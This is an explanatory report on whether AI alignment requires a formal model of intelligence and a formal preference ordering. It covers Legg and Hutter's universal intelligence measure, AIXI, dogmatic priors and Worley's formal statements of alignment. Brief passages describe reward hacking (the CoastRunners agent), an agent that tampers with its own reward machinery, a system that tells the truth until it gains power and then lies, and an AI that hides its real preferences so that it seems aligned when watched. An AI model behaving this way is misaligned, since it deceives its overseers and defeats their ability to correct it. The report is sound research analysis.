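# Does AI alignment require a formal model of intelligence and a formal ranking of preferences?

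## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act in line with the intentions or values of the people they serve. Developers mostly work on it through training, in which people rate or compare a system's answers and engineers use those judgements to adjust the system. Some researchers doubt that training can ever be enough, because they think alignment needs a foundation that training does not supply, such as an account of what intelligence does or a formal ranking of what people prefer.

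In *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model of Intelligence* (July 2025), Andy E. Williams of the Caribbean Center for Collective Intelligence argues that no system can reliably achieve alignment under "conceptual novelty" (roughly, in situations that its existing concepts do not fit) unless it contains a complete set of adaptive functions that can operate on one another's results. He takes the set from his own Functional Model of Intelligence (FMI). Its six internal functions are evaluation, modelling, stability, adaptation, decomposition and bridging (translating between separate bodies of concepts). It also has four external functions, which he assumes every candidate system already has: storage, recall, fast intuitive reasoning and slow deliberate reasoning. The FMI is one example of a functional model of intelligence, which is any account that defines intelligence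 by what it does rather than what it is made of.

In *The Recursive Coherence Principle*, Williams (2025) objected to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements to train a system, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their conduct. He argued that both are attempts to control the results of reasoning that leave the reasoning itself a black box. He wrote, "No amount of feedback, oversight, or optimization can substitute for internal semantic consistency."

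### Four claims that travel together

The wider position is that alignment requires both a formal model of intelligence and a formal ranking of preferences. It combines four claims, which different people hold for different reasons.

The theory claim is that designers must have a formal theory of intelligence before they can reliably build an aligned system. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes close to it in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He thinks the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are "quite dim" without some "science of artificial minds". With such a science, he says, researchers could write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained networks do, and could predict strange failures before seeing them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, takes a milder position in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean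 to Align AI With Human Values?*, that alignment requires an understanding of intelligence but not necessarily a formal model of it.

The architecture claim is that the AI system itself must contain a particular set of functions to stay aligned. Williams set out to prove this claim.

The ordering claim is that people must express human values as a formal preference ordering before they can align a system with them. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a research agenda around the idea. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) summarised the agenda as having an AI learn a person's preferences and then synthesise them into an adequate utility function. Armstrong holds the ordering claim only in a loose sense, because a plan to build a utility function doesn't show that alignment requires one. Formal definitions that equate alignment with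 agreement between two preference orderings assume the claim.

The inference claim is that nobody can learn human preferences from behaviour without a model of how people reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave it a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. Williams could be right about the functions while the theory claim is false, because training might produce a system with all six functions even if its designers understood none of them, just as natural selection produced human brains without a theory of cognition. Soares could be right that engineers need a theory even if that theory showed that aligned minds can have many different architectures. The ordering claim does not depend on the inference claim, because a committee could write down a complete ranking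 of outcomes without observing anyone. The inference claim does not depend on the ordering claim either, because an observer may need a model of human reasoning to interpret people's conduct even when the goal is to learn a set of norms rather than a ranking.

Published positions differ in this way. In a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, Williams rejected the idea of capturing human values in a fixed list of goals or utility axioms, arguing that people are still constructing those values. He compared the attempt to writing the rules of language learning before anyone had invented language. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), also deny that utility functions can represent human values adequately, since some values may have no common measure. They propose other routes to alignment. Soares's argument does not involve a preference ordering.

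That LessWrong comment also shows that the architecture claim is ambiguous. Williams was discussing the Good Regulator Theorem, a result from the study of control systems which holds that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. He concluded that an aligned AI needs a functional model of intelligence because the system it affects includes human minds. This means the machine must contain a model of people, whereas in the July paper the machine must run the functions itself. A system could satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a simple program might store an excellent description of human thinking, and a very capable reasoner might know little about humans.

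### What would refute a claim of necessity

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if it always brings the result about. Petrol is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient, since the car also needs a working engine. Write *A(s)* for "system *s* is reliably aligned" and *F(s)* for "system *s* has the required functions". Necessity is then the statement that *A(s)* implies *F(s)* for every possible system, and sufficiency is the statement that *F(s)* implies *A(s)*. Any one system falls into one of four cells:

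| | Reliably aligned | Not reliably aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the functions | Consistent with both | Refutes sufficiency |
| Lacks the functions | Refutes necessity | Consistent with both |

A single system in the bottom left cell would refute the architecture claim, but no number of systems in the bottom right cell can prove it. Much of the evidence in *The Recursive Coherence Principle* concerns systems in the bottom right cell, namely language models that contradict themselves, make up facts or drift over long conversations. We would expect these failures if the missing functions were necessary, but also if the cause were poor data or a badly chosen training target. They therefore support the architecture claim only to the extent that someone rules out those other causes.

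A proof of necessity can fail in another way, through a gap in the reasoning or an assumption that real systems do not meet. A gap does less damage than a counterexample because it removes the reason for believing the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. A proof can also be about something other than alignment. *The Recursive Coherence Principle* states an "if and only if" theorem, which covers both necessity and sufficiency, but the theorem is about semantic coherence, Williams's term for reasoning steps that preserve the relations giving concepts their meaning.

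The terms "reliably" and "under novelty" make a counterexample to the architecture claim hard to find, even if one exists. "Reliably" covers situations that have not happened yet, and "under novelty" refers to those least like anything on record. If a system without the FMI behaved well for ten years, a defender could reply that it had not yet met a situation new enough to break it. Williams writes that systems lacking the required structure must "eventually" fail, but he does not say by when.

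Ordinary statistical limits based on testing do not cover novel situations. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate *p* is the value at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/*n*. Three thousand clean tests therefore put the failure rate below about one in a thousand. But the calculation assumes that future situations come from the same pool as the tests, and novel situations do not. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an essay in Scientific American, gives an extreme case. It compares the goal "tell humans the truth" with the goal of telling the truth until one gains power over humanity at a set moment, and lying from then on. Systems with these two goals would give the same answers in every test before that moment.

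This makes the architecture claim hard to refute, but it makes it equally hard to show that the FMI works. Even a perfect record from a system with all ten functions would not prove it. The claim becomes testable once someone fixes the numbers, for example by predicting that systems without a bridging function will fail more than one in a hundred tasks of a stated kind within a year. Such a prediction is much weaker than a statement about every possible system.

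### Preferences, utilities and rewards

The ordering and inference claims rely on terms from the theory of choice. As an example, a commuter can cycle to work, ride the bus or drive, and a phone assistant plans her mornings.

A person's preference ordering is a relation that records, for pairs of options, which one she likes at least as much as the other. The usual notation is *x* ≽ *y*, read as "*x* is at least as good as *y*". If cycle ≽ bus holds and bus ≽ cycle does not, she strictly prefers cycling to taking the bus. If both hold, she is indifferent between them.

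The ordering is complete if it compares every pair of options, and hers might not. She may prefer cycling to the bus but be unable to compare cycling with driving, because cycling is good for her health and driving gives her time with her children. That is different from indifference. If she were indifferent, a slightly cheaper parking space would make her choose the car, but if she cannot compare the two, it may not decide the matter.

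Transitivity requires that if cycle ≽ bus and bus ≽ drive, then cycle ≽ drive. A commuter who strictly prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to driving, and driving to cycling violates it.

A utility function *u* assigns numbers to the options so that *u(x)* ≥ *u(y)* exactly when *x* ≽ *y*. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. The ordering must have both properties because any two numbers can be compared and "greater than or equal to" is transitive. (The circular commuter would need *u*(cycle) > *u*(bus) > *u*(drive) > *u*(cycle), which is impossible.) To show that the two properties are enough, score each option by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. For a commuter who ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above driving, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If *x* ≽ *y*, then by transitivity *x*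 is at least as good as every option counted for *y*, so its score is at least as high. If *x* is strictly preferred, its score is higher, because *x* itself is counted for *x* but not for *y*. Completeness guarantees that this covers every pair.

These numbers show only the order of her preferences, so 100, 7 and 0 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. The choice of numbers starts to matter when the options involve chance. Suppose she must choose between the bus for certain and a coin toss between cycling and driving. With 3, 2 and 1, the coin toss averages 2, the same as the bus. With 100, 7 and 0, the coin toss averages 50 and the bus gets 7. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, therefore adds further conditions on how people rank gambles. Under those conditions, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers have meaning.

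A reward function is the numerical signal that engineers train a learning system to maximise, or that an observer infers from someone's behaviour. It need not match anyone's utility function. If engineers reward the phone assistant for early arrivals, it will recommend driving every day, even to a woman who would rather cycle. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. Some differences between reward functions are harmless. They point out that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the preference ordering unchanged.

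Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words instead of specifying it by hand. Google DeepMind (2020) contrasted designers who specify the correct reward function in advance with designers who let an agent learn it from human behaviour or feedback, and noted that the second approach raises a new question about which data the agent should learn from and who can justify that choice. For the commuter, the assistant might watch what she does, ask her to rate each trip, or ask what she wants from her mornings, and these methods may give different answers. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, separates revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if rational and well informed.

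The inference claim arises from that gap. Suppose the assistant records that she drives four mornings in five. She may prefer driving and act on that preference sensibly, or she may prefer cycling and keep oversleeping. The assistant cannot tell which from the record alone. It also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, a model of how a person turns a reward function into behaviour, including mistakes and biases.

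### What each kind of evidence can show

A definition can make it true that alignment requires something without establishing anything about machines. If "aligned" means that a machine's preference ordering agrees with a person's, then alignment requires preference orderings by definition, and the dispute becomes whether that definition is right. Proofs establish more, but only about systems that meet their assumptions. For example, a theorem that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences establishes that the observer must add something, but not how much. That something could be a full theory of the human mind or a few modest assumptions about when people make mistakes.

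Studies of human choice offer evidence on whether people have an ordering of preferences. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Choice data cannot settle whether alignment requires an ordering, however. A critic will conclude that alignment cannot depend on an ordering that people lack, while a defender of the ordering claim can reply that someone must first construct one, or even that alignment with such people is impossible.

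Arguments from the history of engineering are about what builders in other fields achieved before they had a theory. They can make the claim that alignment requires a theory more or less plausible, though minds may differ from bridges and aircraft in the respect that matters. If a formal design with both a model of intelligence and a ranking of preferences worked, it could show that the two together are sufficient under the design's assumptions, but not that a design without them must fail.

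The behaviour of trained models matters because only an actual system could supply the counterexample in the bottom left cell. A critic who offered a trained model as that counterexample would have to show that it is reliably aligned and that it lacks the functions in question. The second may be as hard to show as the first, because "evaluation" and "modelling" are broad words, and a trained network might perform both without any component that an engineer could identify.

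## Formal definitions of intelligence and what they leave out

A definition of intelligence precise enough to calculate with would make it easier to decide whether a system performs functions like "evaluation" and "modelling". It would also be an obvious starting point for the formal theory that the theory claim requires. The best-known attempt is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, computer scientists who both later worked at Google DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared psychologists' definitions and found that many describe an individual who succeeds in surroundings that he or she does not fully know. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula.

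### The universal intelligence measure

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward.

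The score of an agent *π* is

*Υ(π)* = Σ 2^(−*K(μ)*) × *V(π, μ)*, with the sum running over every environment *μ* in *E*.

*V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so the total is finite even if the agent runs forever. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.

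*K(μ)* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a trillion random digits need a program about as long as the string. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix one, which they call the reference machine. The environment's weight in the total is 2^(−*K(μ)*), so each extra bit of complexity halves that weight.

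Some weighting is necessary because *E* is infinite, and infinitely many environments cannot have equal shares of a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. They point out that intelligence tests already assume this principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

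### A worked case and the perfect agent

Suppose *E* contains only two games. Each lasts ten rounds, and in each round the agent presses a left or right button and earns 0.1 if the press is correct. In the steady game, left is always correct. In the alternating game, left is correct in odd rounds and right in even rounds. Suppose the shortest program for the steady game is 2 bits long and the shortest for the alternating game is 5 bits (real programs would be much longer). The steady game then has a weight of 2⁻² = 1/4, and the alternating game has a weight of 2⁻⁵ = 1/32.

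One agent, the repeater, always presses left. It earns 1 in the steady game and 0.5 in the alternating game, so its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.5 = 0.266. Another agent, the alternator, switches between left and right, starting with left. It earns 0.5 in the steady game and 1 in the alternating game, so its score is 1/4 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.156. The repeater scores higher because it does better in the simpler game, which has more weight.

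Neither agent learns, but the agent with the highest possible score does. In the full theory, Hutter named this agent AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its history so far, gives each a probability based on its simplicity, works out the possible results of every course of action, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. In the two-game world, it would press left in round one. Both games reward that press, so it can't yet tell which game it is in. The steady game is still eight times as likely as the alternating game (1/4 against 1/32), so it presses left again. If that press is rewarded, it keeps pressing left and finishes with 1. If not, it must be in the alternating game, so it plays correctly from then on and finishes with 0.9. Its score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.9 = 0.278. No agent can score higher, because no agent can tell the games apart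 before the second press.

The full measure ranks familiar systems sensibly. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would score higher.

However, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) say that the measure is computable only asymptotically, which means that approximations can approach the true value but there is no point at which one can stop. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by distinguishing a definition from a test. Mathematicians have a good definition of a random sequence even though no finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random.

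### How the score depends on the reference machine

A more serious problem is that the ranking can change with the reference machine. On a computer with a built-in instruction for alternating, the alternating game might take 2 bits and the steady game 5. The two games' weights would then swap, and the last column shows the resulting scores.

| Agent | Reward in the steady game | Reward in the alternating game | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
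| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeater | 1 | 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.156 |
| Alternator | 0.5 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.266 |
| Best agent for the first machine | 1 | 0.9 | 0.278 | 0.256 |

On the second machine the alternator, which never learns, beats the agent that was perfect on the first.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. They had some reason to expect this, because changing the machine alters complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, this also limits how many extra mistakes the change can cause.

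Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this protection disappears when the agent has to act. Their proof, which uses a slightly different version of the measure, starts with any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates from it. They then construct a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment gets nearly all the weight.

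Suppose the threatening environment takes 99 per cent of the prior probability. An AIXI agent that uses this machine believes that disobedience almost certainly leads to zero reward for ever, so it values disobedience at 0.01 at most. It therefore does nothing as long as it expects that to earn more than 0.01. It also never discovers its mistake, because an obedient agent can't tell the threatening environment from an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter call this starting belief a dogmatic prior.

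An AIXI agent built for one machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores almost the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable ranking of machines based on how easily each can simulate the others and found that none exists. One could require that the chosen machine be able to imitate a standard one with a short program, but someone would have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement wouldn't exclude much. Suppose a machine is rigged so that the agent breaks its policy only when it expects less than 0.001 from following it. By Leike and Hutter's bound, that machine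 needs just ten extra bits to imitate the standard one.

### Definitions that score separate abilities

Other definitions break intelligence into parts and score each one. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) defines it as a sum of five terms, each with an adjustable weight. The first, knowledge, is how closely the system's model of the world matches the real one. The second, planning, is how close the chosen actions come to the goal, divided by the time the system took to choose them. The other three measure how much new data improves the system's knowledge, planning and speed. The paper scores the match between two states of the world as 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance between them, so a perfect match scores 1 and a poor one scores near 0.

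Suppose we compare two phone assistants that plan a commuter's route to work, leaving out the learning terms. The first has a perfect map, so it scores 1 for knowledge, but it takes four seconds to find a perfect route, so it scores 1/4 for planning. The second has a map that still shows a demolished bridge, so it scores lower for knowledge, say 0.5, but it scores 1 for planning because it takes one second to find a route that is perfect on that map. With every weight set to 1, the second assistant scores higher, 1.5 to 1.25. If knowledge counts three times as much, the first scores higher, 3.25 to 2.5. The choice of weights therefore affects the result, as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter. The second assistant gets full marks for planning even if its route crosses the missing bridge, because Sritriratanarak and Garcia judge a plan within the system's own model of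 the world and treat the error about the bridge as a failure of knowledge.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they have not worked out how to measure the terms in their formula. They want a definition that people can test from the outside, but the knowledge term compares the system's internal model with reality, and an outsider would have to infer that model from behaviour. The formula also adds the improvement in a world model, which is a collection of objects, actions and relationships, to ordinary numbers without a rule for converting one into the other. They conclude that an absolute test of intelligence is probably impossible because the people running it have only partial knowledge of the world.

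*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves out knowledge. It defines a skill as the ability to achieve a specific goal under known conditions, and intelligence as the ability to create new skills that achieve goals under unknown conditions. This develops the second half of Legg and Hutter's phrase. Chollet observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that "achieving goals" refers to skill at tasks, while "in a wide range of environments" refers to generality and adaptation. A system that knew a great deal but could not learn anything new would have some intelligence under Sritriratanarak and Garcia's definition but none under the 2025 definition.

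Legg and Hutter define intelligence without listing abilities. They treat it as the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, and add that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. If they are right, the definition of intelligence does not support the architecture claim. Anyone who thinks that a particular list is necessary, such as the functions in Williams's FMI, has to argue separately that nothing else could produce the same effect.

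### The goal is an input

All these definitions take the goal as given. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment issues the rewards, so it determines what counts as success. If someone rewired the steady game to reward the right button, the repeater's reward would fall from 1 to 0 without any change in the repeater. Nothing in the formula makes one wiring better than the other. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula likewise includes a desired state of the world but sets no condition on what that state should be. They treat having a goal as a separate property, agency, and say that even a simple control system can have it without being intelligent.

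Leike and Hutter imagine an agent that calculates exactly as AIXI does but minimises reward, and they call it AIXI's twin sister. It gets the lowest possible score, although it is just as competent as AIXI, and replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* would turn one into the other. A low score can therefore mean either incompetence or great skill in pursuing the opposite goal, and a high score shows only that an agent is good at doing whatever the environments reward.

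If *E* were restricted to environments that reward what people value, a high score would be some evidence of alignment. But whoever chose those environments would already need to know what people value, and the definition of intelligence would not help them learn it.

A formal definition of this kind is therefore not sufficient for alignment. It could still be necessary, but defenders of the theory claim would have to show what the definition lets designers do that they could not do otherwise.

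### Predicting how a system pursues its goal

A formal definition of intelligence would most plausibly help alignment researchers to predict behaviour. Legg and Hutter observe that a perfect agent with complete control over its own rewards would give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare with taking drugs. Their purpose was to explain why the reward should come from outside the agent, but the observation is also a warning to engineers. If an environment lets an agent interfere with the machinery that issues rewards, and interfering earns more reward than the intended task, then an agent that interferes will score higher there than one that does the task. The CoastRunners boat-racing agent was a mild case of the same problem.

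A second prediction from the dogmatic prior is that an agent's behaviour depends on its starting beliefs as well as its goal and competence. Two AIXI agents could receive identical rewards and behave quite differently because one expects disaster if it departs from a routine. The natural remedy is to make agents explore. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to approach the best possible performance on average in every computable environment. To do so, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A designer therefore has to choose between an agent that may never test its false beliefs and one that may do serious damage by testing them.

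The theory also gives a reason to doubt guarantees about new situations. In a thought experiment by Legg and Hutter, a questioner asks "Yes or no?" about each of twenty ten-dollar notes. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note an intelligent player has learned to say "yes". But the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence consists in taking the action most likely to succeed given what one knows. Even the most intelligent agent can therefore fail badly when the world departs from its experience, and Williams wants alignment to hold in that kind of situation.

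These predictions are about ideal agents that maximise expected reward exactly. Engineers use rewards to adjust a neural network, but the finished network may not seek reward. Before applying the predictions to a real system, researchers must therefore establish how closely it resembles the ideal. The score also tells us little about what happens inside a system. Leike and Hutter note that a long enough stored table of AIXI's first moves would score almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs, but it is a serious gap for someone like Soares, who wants a science of artificial minds.

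### Whether there is one thing to define

Some philosophers think the search for a single measure of intelligence is a mistake. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists from pluralists. Realists believe that intelligence is the same process in every system, and that scientists can discover it and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists reject these claims and hold that there are many kinds of intelligence, each of which makes sense only in its own surroundings.

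Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. This works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are a better guide. A pluralist sees no sense in asking whether the ant or a forest animal is the better navigator overall.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a narrower objection. They accept something close to Legg and Hutter's phrase, defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, but they reject reducing it to a single number. They see no way to sort and weight the vast number of possible goals and environments that isn't arbitrary. They argue that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible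 will give a very different figure.

Leike and Hutter's theorem supports their case by showing how much a ranking can shift when the weights change. It does not prove it, because someone may still find a principled way to choose the reference machine.

Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal are solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, by different methods. They add that physics has universal laws despite the variety of things in the world. Pluralists answer that "route planning" is a description that human observers impose on the ant, and that the comparison with physics assumes what realists need to prove.

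Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Realists can also point to how researchers use the term. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes Legg and Hutter's definition as among the closest to a consensus that covers both humans and other agents. But that agreement covers only the definition's wording, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel largely accept, and not the disputed weights.

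If one agent earns at least as much as another in every environment and more in at least one, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. The best agent in the table beats the repeater this way, with 1 and 0.9 against 1 and 0.5. But a realist can't use this comparison to do without weights, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent beats another this way across all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that behaves differently, some environment gives the policy full reward from the point where the two diverge and gives the rival nothing.

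Comparisons without weights are therefore possible only within a limited set of environments that someone has chosen for a purpose. This is a weaker realism, but easier to defend. It resembles what Oldenburg and colleagues describe as an intermediate position, in which a researcher believes in one underlying process but still tests systems one domain at a time.

The dispute affects how people approach alignment. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that realists tend to look for universal principles that would align any system, while pluralists prefer safeguards for particular uses, such as medicine or driving. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make, so they warn against inferring broad competence from success on one type of test. It seems reasonable to be just as cautious about inferring broad alignment from one type of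 test.

If the pluralists are right, nobody can have a formal theory of intelligence in general. The claim that reliable alignment requires such a theory would then imply that reliable alignment is impossible, unless its defenders accepted separate theories for separate kinds of system. Soares's version of the claim might still hold with that change, because a science of how trained networks work would not need to rank them against other kinds of system, such as ants.

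## Alignment stated as agreement between two preference orderings

Definitions of intelligence take the goal as given, so a definition of alignment has to say how an AI system's goals should relate to people's. Worley (2018), in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, announced a formal statement meant to do this and to make explicit the philosophical assumptions behind talk of AI "aligned with human values". He reaches it through five numbered versions, most of which fix a fault in the previous one. In each version, the human may be one person or humanity treated as a single agent.

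### From utility functions to orderings

The simplest proposal is that the AI should have the same utility function as humanity. Worley rejects it because humanity may not have consistent preferences, and because an AI will probably care about some things that people don't, such as details of its own implementation. He also rejects a rule that the AI must value every option at least as highly as people do, because one agent's utility numbers can't be compared with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this difficulty with two people who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, though one may love Cardiff and the other may dislike all three cities.

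Worley therefore compares only the order of the options. He wants the AI to prefer one option to another whenever the human does, to be free to prefer either when the human has no preference, and never to reverse a human preference. Write *h(x)* for the human's utility from option *x* and *a(x)* for the AI's. Statement 1 is that the AI is aligned over a set of choices if, for every *x* and *y* in the set,

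*h(x)* ≤ *h(y)* implies *a(x)* ≤ *a(y)*.

The following check is original to this report, not Worley's. The formula differs in two ways from what he says he wants.

Suppose the commuter is indifferent between the bus and the tram, so *h*(bus) = *h*(tram). Then *h*(bus) ≤ *h*(tram), so *a*(bus) ≤ *a*(tram). Likewise, *h*(tram) ≤ *h*(bus), so *a*(tram) ≤ *a*(bus). The AI must therefore be indifferent too, although he wanted it to be free to prefer either.

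Suppose the AI gives every option a utility of 7. The right-hand side of the formula is then always 7 ≤ 7, so the implication never fails, and the AI counts as aligned even though it is indifferent to whether the commuter reaches the office or is run over by a lorry.

Strict inequalities repair both faults:

*h(x)* < *h(y)* implies *a(x)* < *a(y)*.

| The AI's preferences | Worley's description | Statement 1 | Strict version |
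| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same order as the human's | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Agree wherever the human has a preference, but break one of the human's ties | Aligned | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Indifferent to everything | Not aligned | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Reverse one human preference | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |

The third row assumes that the human has at least one preference. "If P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", so the strict version means that *a(y)* ≤ *a(x)* implies *h(y)* ≤ *h(x)*, which is Statement 1 with the human and the AI swapped. Worley's implication runs in the wrong direction for what he wants.

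His original formula has a use elsewhere. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when engineers can safely train a system on a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. They call a proxy a "simplification" if it never reverses the true order, keeps every tie, and ties at least one pair that the true reward separates. The first two conditions make up Statement 1, so an AI that satisfies it either has the human's exact ordering or has erased some of the human's distinctions. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy that erases all of them trivial and exclude it, but Worley's formula does not exclude it.

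Skalse and colleagues also study a weaker condition, which requires only that the proxy never rank one outcome above another that is truly better. For example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, but its proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. No set of clean rooms that scores higher on the proxy is worth less to the owner, so Skalse and colleagues call the pair of rewards "unhackable". The proxy still fails the strict condition, because the owner prefers all three rooms clean to only the attic and bedroom, while the robot is indifferent and has no reason to clean the kitchen.

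Statement 2 drops utility functions because they require complete and transitive preferences, which Worley thinks is too much to assume of people, and even of an AI with limited computing power. (He also says they require antisymmetric preferences, but antisymmetry would rule out indifference between different options, and the theorem on utility functions does not need it.) Under Statement 2, the AI is aligned if it finds *y* at least as good as *x* whenever the human does. Worley assumes only that, in each ordering, every option is at least as good as itself and some pairs of options can be compared.

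This version has the same two faults, and it also treats two similar cases in opposite ways. If the commuter is indifferent between two options, the AI must be indifferent too, but if she cannot compare them, the AI may rank them in any way.

Circular preferences cause more trouble. For the circular commuter, Statement 2 requires the AI to find cycling at least as good as the bus, the bus at least as good as driving, and driving at least as good as cycling. If the AI's own preferences are transitive, it must be indifferent between all three. If Statement 2 used strict preferences, no AI with transitive preferences could be aligned with her. Leaving out the numbers therefore doesn't remove the need for consistent preferences, though whether real people have them is a separate question.

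### Orderings over thoughts

The first two statements do not define "choice", which could be a belief, an action or an outcome. Worley wants a single kind of thing to rank, and he takes it from phenomenology, the philosophical study of conscious experience. Statement 3 replaces choices with "noemata", the objects of conscious experience, or roughly thoughts. He holds that every thought has a purpose and therefore a value, so an agent can rank its thoughts, although the ranking is only approximate and indifference is the most common result. The condition is otherwise the same as in Statement 2.

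This step requires the AI to have experiences. Worley asserts that any AI worth calling AI rather than a computer program "will be phenomenally conscious". He offers no evidence, and his wording makes the claim partly true by definition. Many people would reject it. Legg and Hutter's measure, for example, scores an agent on the rewards it earns, whether or not it experiences anything. Because of this premise, Statement 3 would not classify a system without experiences as aligned or misaligned, even though such a system could still make plans and carry them out against people's wishes.

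However, the formulas barely depend on this premise. They require a system that represents options internally and ranks them. If we replace "thoughts" with "internal representations", the remaining statements read the same and the dispute about consciousness is no longer relevant.

Assuming a preference ordering for the human is harder, because if the human is humanity as a whole, someone has to combine the thoughts of billions of people into one ordering. Worley is confident that some approximation is possible but concedes that working out how would probably amount to solving many fundamental questions in ethics and the theory of knowledge.

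Statement 4 accounts for the fact that the AI and the human cannot rank the same thoughts, because neither has access to the other's. The AI can only model what the human thinks and how the human ranks it. Statement 4 counts the AI as aligned if its own ordering follows the ordering in that model. Worley objects that an AI could pass with a very crude model of the human, and that the human would have no way to check. If the phone assistant had recorded only that the commuter prefers arriving to not arriving, it would pass whatever it did about her health or her time with her children.

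Statement 5 keeps this condition and adds the same condition with the roles reversed, so the human's own ordering must also follow the ordering in her model of the AI. Worley summarises the two conditions as requiring that the AI learn the human's values and that the human know enough about the AI to believe it shares them. He keeps both because an AI that had to satisfy only the second could hide its real preferences and appear aligned when someone was looking.

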